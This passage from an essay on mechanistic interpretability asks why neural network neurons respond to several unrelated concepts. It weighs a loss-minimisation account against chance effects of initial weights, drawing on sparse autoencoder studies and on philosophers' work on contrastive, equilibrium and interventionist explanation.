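Determining whether neurons are scarce requires knowing how many features would be useful. The working definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* is little help, because it counts a property as a feature only if a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to it. Under this definition, two properties that shared a neuron in networks of every size would not be separate features, so their sharing would not be evidence against the loss account.

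Gurnee and colleagues instead count only properties that most people would recognise. This avoids the circularity, but the count then depends on how finely people divide concepts, as the example of capital letters shows.

The usual tool for listing features automatically is the sparse autoencoder, each of whose neurons corresponds to a direction in the layer it reconstructs. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic had released that year:

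| Directions available | Never active in a sample of 10 million tokens | Directions in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Larger autoencoders had more directions in use, so none of these figures is a count of the model's features. Templeton and colleagues say that their list is incomplete, and they found that rarer concepts needed larger autoencoders to get their own direction. The method also starts from the assumption that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so finding millions of directions is not independent evidence of this.

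Sparse autoencoders can also mix features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* gives an example of an autoencoder that represents four concepts with three directions and can use two directions at a time. Each direction nearly matched one concept at the start of training, but training turned the directions into mixtures because this gave a lower reconstruction error than any unmixed set could reach. If we use such an autoencoder to measure polysemanticity in another network, some of the mixing we find may come from the autoencoder.

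The same paper proposes a check on existing measures of polysemanticity. If a measure is valid, autoencoders that it rates as less polysemantic should need more active directions or make larger errors. None of the widely used measures clearly passed this check on autoencoders trained on two families of language models. A resource-intensive method, in which a language model writes and tests descriptions of the directions, did worse than much simpler measures. The theory behind the check makes strong assumptions, so failing it doesn't prove that a measure is useless, but the results are a reason not to rely on any single measure.

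Words with several senses cause a different error. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* compared pairs of sentences in nine language models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In all nine, pairs containing the same word with different meanings activated more similar sets of neurons than pairs containing different words with the same meaning.

Sparse autoencoders still produce directions that respond to several concepts. Between 18% and 36% of the directions active for words with several senses failed to distinguish those senses. For GPT-2, using four times as many directions hardly changed the result. One direction responded about equally to both senses of 232 words. The paper interprets this as a representation of word form, but a direction that responds to "foot", "church" and "dance" can't simply represent the form of one word.

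The correction for individual neurons is much smaller than one might expect from these figures. When the researchers adjusted a standard score to account for word form in GPT-2, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons it had flagged as polysemantic lost that label. They describe the adjustment as conservative. Word form also doesn't explain the neurons that respond to compound phrases with no words in common. It makes counts of polysemantic neurons less reliable, but most of the flagged neurons still need another explanation.

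### The missing comparison

Two findings from full-scale models favour loss minimisation over chance as the explanation for shared neurons. Some important features get their own neurons whatever the random seed, and models divided into experts seem to share neurons less than undivided models of the same total size. Models also perform worse when sharing is prevented, which favours the loss explanation too, but the drop partly reflects the methods used to prevent it. The results on scale and the differences between seeds fit both explanations.

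A decisive test would have to change the number of neurons while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Researchers would train networks of several widths on the same data, with several seeds for each width, and track a fixed list of features across them. They would check whether a single neuron can detect each feature and which other features activate that neuron. The Pythia models don't provide this test because they differ in depth as well as width. The mixture-of-experts comparisons change the architecture, and Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of seeds tracked neurons instead of pairs of features.

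The results would be informative even without a complete list of features. If random initial weights cause most of the sharing, the number of shared neurons should fall by about half each time the width doubles, and the pairs of features that share a neuron should differ from seed to seed. If a shortage of neurons causes it, frequent and important features should stop sharing first, at roughly the same width for every seed. Pairs that recur across seeds would suggest that the loss also influences which features share a neuron, especially if those features rarely occur together.

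The main difficulty is that ordinary text may contain more useful features than there are neurons in any network that is practical to train. Some sharing in the widest network would then fit either explanation. Researchers could avoid this problem by adding a known number of artificial features to ordinary data, or by training on a narrow domain whose features they can list. They could then give a network more neurons than there are useful features and see whether any features still share a neuron.

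## What would a satisfying answer to "why?" contain?

Experiments of this kind would show how sharing changes with a network's width and random seed. Whether the results explain *why* neurons are polysemantic depends on what the person asking wants to know. Philosophers of science have studied why-questions, and their work is useful here because in some disputes about polysemantic neurons, the two sides are correctly answering different questions.

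### Why this rather than that?

Van Fraassen (1980) argued in *The Scientific Image* that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the question usually leaves its alternatives unspoken. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he chose the apple over other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second question. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the *contrast class*.

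The question "Why does neuron 4e:55 respond to cats and cars?" is ambiguous in the same way. A shortage of neurons might explain why the neuron responds to something besides cats, but not why it responds to cars rather than trumpets, or why the mixture is on this neuron rather than its neighbour.

Changing the contrast can leave a question with no answer. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and most of them never do. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers don't, his syphilis is a good answer. But if every member of his country club has untreated syphilis and someone asks why he is the only one with paresis, his syphilis doesn't explain it. Likewise, the features in the networks of Lecomte and colleagues are equally frequent and equally important, so no property of the features themselves can explain why two of them share a neuron and two others don't.

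Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that we explain an event by giving its causes. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton asks which of an event's many causes explain it. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year and not in other years. If other countries had the same drought, it can't explain why the famine is in India and not there, but India's lack of food reserves might. Lipton proposes that an explanation should cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case used for comparison.

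A well-chosen comparison also holds fixed everything the two cases share, even factors nobody has identified. This is useful for neural networks because nobody has a complete list of their features. Two networks trained on the same text from different random seeds had the same features available to learn. If a pair of features shares a neuron in only one network, the content of the text can't have caused the difference.

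*Explanation's Many Contrasts* describes as commonly accepted the view that most or all explanations involve contrasts. Temple (1988), for example, disagreed in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, arguing that contrastive and plain readings of a why-question should be equivalent when properly understood. The dispute matters little for polysemantic neurons. The contrast has to be stated somewhere, but one can always write it into the plain question: "Why did the network store both features and not drop one?"

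### Five contrasts

Asking why neural networks pack several concepts into one neuron can mean asking at least five different questions, each about why one thing happens rather than another. For each question, the table gives the factor that makes the difference and a pair of cases that differ in that factor.

| Why do features… | What makes the difference | Cases to compare |
|---|---|---|
| share a neuron, rather than one being dropped? | How rarely they occur together, how important they are, and whether a nonlinear output can remove interference | The two-feature model at *p* = 0.1 and at *p* = 0.9 |
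| mix in single neurons, rather than only overlap in the layer? | How their directions lie relative to the neuron axes, which depends on the activation function, penalties and optimiser | A linear hidden layer and one with a ReLU and tied output weights |
| share a neuron although others are idle? | Random initial weights, plus an influence that concentrates each feature on one neuron | Two features that start strongest on the same neuron with opposite signs, and two that start strongest on different neurons |
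| share with this partner, rather than another? | Initial weights if the features are interchangeable, and possibly how often they occur together if they aren't | The same network trained from two seeds |
| mix in this training run, rather than another? | The seed, the learning rate, the starting biases or the optimiser | Jermyn and colleagues' networks with low and high learning rates |

The loss matters most for the choice between sharing and dropping. It can be identical for every answer to the question about idle neurons, and nearly identical for the answers about different training runs. People who disagree about whether the loss explains polysemantic neurons may therefore both be right, if they have different rows in mind.

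Asking only whether an explanation makes the outcome probable doesn't avoid these distinctions. Van Fraassen considers a proposal of this kind by Bengt Hansson, on which a good answer makes the event more probable than the alternatives are on average. By that standard, vitamin C would explain recovery from a cold because almost everyone who takes it recovers, even though almost everyone recovers without it too.

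The explanation "the neurons are mixed because training minimised the loss" can fail for the same reason. In a linear hidden layer with no penalty and no preferred direction, mixed neurons are just as certain before training, when the weights are random, as they are afterwards. Training strongly affects which features the layer represents and how well later layers can separate them, but in this case not whether the neurons are mixed.

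### Can an optimum explain without a history?

The loss account explains an outcome by showing that it is the best one available. Biologists and physicists often give explanations of this type, which leave out how the outcome came about. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the example of a cup of coffee that is at the temperature of the office because it has been standing there for hours. To explain its temperature, we don't need to know how hot it was when someone poured it.

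Elliott Sober's *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) discusses the general idea. One of his standard examples is R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. Every animal has one mother and one father. If 50 males and 100 females have 300 young, males average six each and females three, so parents who produce more sons will have more grandchildren. Sons then become more common until the advantage disappears. Sober's *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* (2000) lists some of the assumptions, such as random mating and parents who differ in their mix of sons and daughters. If the assumptions hold, the ratio moves to 1:1 from any starting point and stays there.

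Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* describes Sober's distinction between global and local equilibria, which is important for neural networks. A system reaches a *global* equilibrium from any starting point, except for a few states it can never leave. It reaches a *local* equilibrium only from a certain range of starting points, so the explanation has to include the fact that the system started within that range. The narrower the range, the more history the explanation has to include.

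If training always reached the lowest loss, the loss account would be an explanation by global equilibrium and would not need to describe the route training took. But even in the model with two features and one hidden unit, training can settle in more than one place. Suppose the model has no biases, both features are equally important and rare, and training follows the slope of the loss in small steps from small random weights. If the two weights start with opposite signs, they normally end near 1 and −1, where sharing the unit lowers the loss. If they start with the same sign, they keep it and both end at a size of 0.71. This is McGrath's averaging solution, which is no better than dropping a feature.

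Random weights have the same sign half the time. The hidden unit responds to both features whether or not the signs match, so a researcher would call it polysemantic in every run. But sharing has an advantage over dropping in only about half of these polysemantic units, so that advantage can't explain the rest.

Selection and training can't make progress from some starting points. In Sober's biological example, selection can't bring back a trait that has died out, however useful it would be. Similarly, training can't improve Jermyn and colleagues' networks if their biases start too low for any neuron to activate.

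### Using trained networks to explain brains

Neuroscientists have used optimisation to answer why-questions about the brain. *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains* (Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs, 2023) describes how researchers optimise an artificial network for a task that people perform, then check whether it develops the same properties as people. If it does, the demands of the task may explain why brains have those properties. Kanwisher and colleagues report successes for vision and hearing.

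This reasoning treats a trained network as one good solution to the task. It works best for properties that nearly all good solutions have. Mixed neurons were not such a property in Jermyn and colleagues' networks, because whether they appeared depended on the learning rate. Suppose a neuroscientist had found mixed neurons in a brain area and compared it only with a network trained at a low learning rate. The two would have matched, but not because of the task. Training networks with several seeds and learning rates would have revealed the problem.

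### Is an explanation by optimum causal?

Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation that leaves out the history gives any causes. Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, discusses the view that it is a "censored" causal explanation, which omits the details of the causes behind it. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues that many optimality models explain even though they are too idealised to represent the causes accurately at all. Pendergraft answers that equilibrium explanations are still causal. They describe the constraints on a system's behaviour and what has to be present for it to reach equilibrium, though not the particular path it took.

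We can assess the loss account without deciding whether equilibrium explanations are causal. On either view, something has to bring the system to the equilibrium. In Fisher's model of the sex ratio, parents who produce more of the rarer sex have more grandchildren, which pushes the ratio back towards 1:1. A table of losses for different arrangements of neurons doesn't include anything that moves the network towards the best one. It becomes an equilibrium explanation only if we add that following the slope of the loss leads from typical starting weights to that arrangement.

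### By-products mistaken for adaptations

Biologists have argued for decades about explanations of this kind. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared some traits of organisms to spandrels, the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. Anyone who puts a dome on round arches gets such spaces, but the mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of dividing organisms into separate traits and inventing an advantage for each one. When one story failed, they said, biologists looked for another instead of asking whether the trait had any advantage.

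Polysemantic neurons could be spandrels, or by-products of training, in several ways. If a network represents two features as directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, although the rotation has no effect on the loss. In the networks of Lecomte and colleagues, features can end up sharing a neuron by chance while other neurons are unused. Hänni and colleagues proved that the AND of every pair of features can be read from a wide enough layer of random weights, so an elaborate mixture that a researcher can decode need not result from optimisation.

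Naomi Saphra made a related complaint in her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), arguing that researchers who study only the finished network treat it as if it had appeared in its final form. It is hard to distinguish a correct explanation of a structure's purpose from a merely pleasing one without looking at how the structure developed during training. A structure that was useful early in training might also remain after it stops being useful, as Gurnee and colleagues suspected of some duplicate neurons in GPT-2.

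These criticisms show that an advantage is not enough to explain a trait, but there are several good replies to any stronger conclusion.

Researchers know far more about what a neural network was optimised for than biologists know about what an animal was selected for. A biologist has to infer which traits increased the number of offspring in past environments. A network's training objective is a formula, so researchers can calculate how its value changes if two features stop sharing a neuron. In the toy models, this takes a few lines of algebra. The claim that sharing is useful is therefore much easier to check than most claims about adaptation, though the check doesn't show how the sharing arose.

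Another reply is that an explanation can be good before anyone knows the mechanism. In his textbook on the philosophy of biology, Sober points out that Fisher had no evidence of genes for the sex ratio when he built his model. Geoff Parker had no evidence of the relevant genes either when he modelled how long dung flies should copulate, and many biologists took his model seriously. Sober doesn't deny that finding the genes would be relevant, but he thinks the explanation doesn't strictly require it. By the same reasoning, one can explain, without following thousands of training steps, why a network packs several concepts into a single neuron.

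This reply is weaker for networks that get stuck. In Fisher's model, selection can change the sex ratio only if parents differ in the mix of sons and daughters they have. A two-feature network whose weights start with the same sign has no comparable route to improvement, because no small change in the weights leads towards the better arrangement.

A complete history also has limits as an explanation. Lipton imagines a car that produces thick black smoke, and a being who lists all the laws and conditions from which the smoke follows. The list might not help the owner, because many of the conditions are also necessary for the car to run normally. An explanation of why the car is smoking *rather than running normally* would be much more useful. Similarly, a record of every weight at every training step, together with the data and the update rule, accounts for the final network exactly, but we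 can't tell from it which details to change to get neurons that each represent one concept. For that, we need to compare this run with one that produced such neurons.

The claim that something is a by-product also needs evidence. Lecomte and colleagues provided some by predicting how many neurons would be shared and then counting them. Without such evidence, saying that a language model's polysemantic neurons are probably accidents of training is as speculative as saying that they are all useful. A by-product can also acquire a use. The spandrels of St Mark's hold mosaics, and later layers can come to depend on neurons that two features shared by chance.

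### Function, mechanism and development

Two explanations of the same thing can look like rivals because they concern different aspects of it. In an example van Fraassen adapts from Aristotle, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The father probably wanted to hear that they were expecting company. But if they were rewiring the house and he feared a short circuit, the son's answer would be the one he needed. Both answers are true in both situations, and what the father wants to know determines which one is useful to him.

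Ernst Mayr drew a similar distinction for biology in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961). He asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started migrating on the night of 25 August. One answer is that shortening days and a mass of cold air set it off. Another is that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New England winter. Mayr called the first kind of cause *proximate* and the second *ultimate*. In *On Aims and Methods of Ethology* (1963), Niko Tinbergen divided the study of behaviour into four questions, about its immediate causes, survival value, development in the individual and evolution.

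For a neuron in a trained network, three of Tinbergen's questions have clear counterparts. Take the two-feature unit with weights of 1 and −1:

- *Mechanism:* it responds to both features because both have large weights on it, and the output ReLU removes the negative reading for the absent one.
- *Function:* storing both features gives a lower loss than dropping one, as long as they are rare.
- *Development:* the weights started with opposite signs, and training increased their size.

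None of these answers replaces the others. The mechanism would be the same if someone had set the weights by hand, and the function would be the same if training had taken a different route. (Evolution has no close counterpart, unless one counts the way researchers choose and copy successful designs.)

The answer about function is the odd one, because it seems to put the effect before the cause. The arrangement of the neurons determines the loss, yet this answer uses the low loss to explain the arrangement. Van Fraassen tells a story with a similar reversal. A tower on a French estate casts its shadow over a terrace every evening, and we would normally explain the length of the shadow by the height of the tower. The maid instead explains the height of the tower by the shadow. She says the owner built it that high so that its shadow would fall on the terrace where he had first declared his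 love to a woman he later killed.

This explanation works only because the owner knew how long the shadow would be and built accordingly. Similarly, a low loss can explain an arrangement of neurons only if something in training steers the weights towards it. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, so the function of sharing neurons between concepts can explain why sharing is present if each small step towards it lowered the loss. If the weights merely ended up in an arrangement that works well, that function explains the network's performance but not why the arrangement arose.

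Distinguishing between questions doesn't always reconcile explanations, though. The loss account and the incidental account of Lecomte and colleagues can each be right about different neurons. They can also both be right about the same neuron if a shortage of neurons explains why it has two features and the initial weights explain which two. But if both claim to explain why a particular network has 1,000 shared neurons instead of none, they compete, and which is right depends on what would happen if the network had more neurons or different initial weights.

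### What would change under intervention?

In van Fraassen's account, context determines which factors are relevant. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued that without limits on what counts as relevant, anything could explain anything. If van Fraassen added limits, he would have to accept that explaining is an objective virtue of theories, beyond fitting the observations, and he didn't want to accept that.

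James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) proposes an objective standard for explanations, which Franklin-Hall summarises in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (2016). An explanation of an outcome must at least give information about its causes. One thing causes another if, in some circumstances, a surgical change to the first would change the second. A good explanation therefore answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) builds a formal theory on the same idea and combines it with an account of how people communicate.

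Franklin-Hall notes that large-scale properties can pass this test as easily as microscopic ones, which helps the loss account. A feature's activation probability doesn't appear in any single training step, but if changing it from 0.9 to 0.1 makes a network store two features where it used to store one, that probability is a cause of the sharing.

The test also clarifies what an equilibrium explains. Suppose an animal has two traits, A and B, and a fraction *x* of the population has A. Animals with A have 1.5 − *x* offspring on average and those with B have 0.5 + *x*, so each trait does better when it is rare. Whether the population starts with 20% or 80% of A, it settles at *x* = 0.5, where the two averages are equal. Giving animals with A another 0.2 offspring moves the equilibrium to 0.6. In this model, the advantage of each trait is therefore a cause of the final ratio, but the starting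 point is not.

In the two-feature network, making the features more frequent can turn sharing from the better arrangement into the worse one, and flipping the sign of one starting weight can change which arrangement training finds. An explanation that mentions only frequency therefore omits the effect of the starting weights.

"Minimising loss" is harder to test, because it isn't obvious what to compare it with. One option is an untrained network, but a linear layer would have mixed neurons even without training. Another is to add an L1 penalty on the activations, but training would still minimise something. A third is to keep the objective and change the data or the number of neurons, which is the kind of change the loss account makes predictions about. It would be clearer to say that neurons are polysemantic because useful features are rare and outnumber the neurons, and that minimising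 loss is the process by which these conditions lead to polysemantic neurons.

Few of the experiments on language models are surgical in Woodward's sense. The SoLU activation function made sharing harder but also changed the size of the activations, and dividing a model into experts changes how much computation it does per token. Changing the random seed comes much closer, since the data, architecture and objective stay the same. Widening a layer is somewhere in between. It relieves a shortage of neurons, but it also makes random vectors overlap less, which affects early training independently of the shortage.

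### Four requirements

These arguments lead to four requirements for an explanation of polysemantic neurons. It should specify the alternative it contrasts them with and predict how much concepts share neurons. It should also hold for other seeds and optimisers, or else account for their effects, and it should be falsifiable.

**Naming the contrast.** The full loss account names a contrast, because it explains why a network shares neurons instead of dropping features. The short version, that neurons are polysemantic because sharing is efficient, omits the contrast, so it appears to explain all five rows of the table. The account needs further premises to explain why single neurons mix concepts, or why a particular pair such as dogs and cars shares a neuron.

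The incidental account is more explicit, because Lecomte and colleagues gave their networks at least one neuron for every feature, which rules out a shortage of neurons as the cause. This also limits the account, because it doesn't establish what proportion of shared neurons would be due to chance in a network with too few neurons.

Both accounts **predict the amount** of polysemanticity well in toy models. In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, importance and kurtosis determine each feature's capacity exactly, and Guo and colleagues predicted from the loss how many features their larger networks would represent. But these predictions are for a whole layer, and the loss account has no general formula for how many features a single neuron will represent.

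The incidental account has a formula for single neurons, the collision count *n*²/4*m*, which fitted the trained networks fairly well. Dividing it by *m* gives the fraction of neurons that are shared, *n*²/4*m*². This fraction can't exceed one quarter if there are at least as many neurons (*m*) as features (*n*).

Neither account can yet predict the amount of sharing in a language model, because both need the number of useful features, which is not yet known. Choosing the number that gives the observed amount of sharing would not help, since almost any observation would then fit.

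Minimising loss explains superposition fairly well for the layer as a whole, since even the small networks that missed the best arrangement still had superposition. It explains individual neurons less well, because the learning rate and the starting biases affected how many of them represented only one concept. Supporters of the loss account can accept this if they claim that loss explains only the amount of superposition, and that other causes explain what individual neurons represent.

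In the incidental account, the random seed is part of the explanation, so a new seed should produce different pairs of features sharing a neuron, but roughly the same number of pairs. Each pair of features has the same small chance of a benign collision, so the standard deviation is about the square root of the expected number. This estimate ignores what happens after malign collisions. With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, we should expect about 16 shared neurons, with a standard deviation of about four.

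In Lecomte and colleagues' derivation, the largest initial weight wins partly because the benefit to each weight is proportional to its size. Adam rescales the steps, so the derivation doesn't show that the same weights would win under Adam, though they might.

A satisfying answer should be falsifiable. The loss account is, and it seems to have failed for the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, whose apparent gain from sharing neurons came from a flaw in the task. It would also count against the account if rare features regularly had their own neurons while frequent and important ones shared.

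In full-scale models, however, the account is easy to defend against contrary results. If neurons are still polysemantic after a network has doubled in width, one can say that the network must have found more useful features. Gould and Lewontin complained about this move, and the working definition of a feature makes it even easier. Lipton's 1990 paper helps to separate what is acceptable here from what isn't. The speed at which a star moves away explains the red shift of its light, even though the red shift is an essential part of our evidence for the speed. Similarly, a surplus of features may cause the sharing from which we infer it. But that sharing can't also be evidence that the explanation is right. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, for instance from features that researchers have counted in advance.

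The exact form of the incidental account is easier to refute. It would count against the account if the same pairs of features shared a neuron under many different seeds, or if far more than a quarter of the neurons in a layer were polysemantic. In the SoLU experiment, people could quickly find a clear interpretation for only 35% of the neurons in ordinary language models. If most of the others have several unrelated features, chance collisions can't be the main explanation. This test isn't decisive, because a neuron can be hard to interpret without being polysemantic, and the formula was derived for neurons without a ReLU of their own. A looser version, in which *some* accident of training causes the sharing, is compatible with any of these results, so it explains much less.
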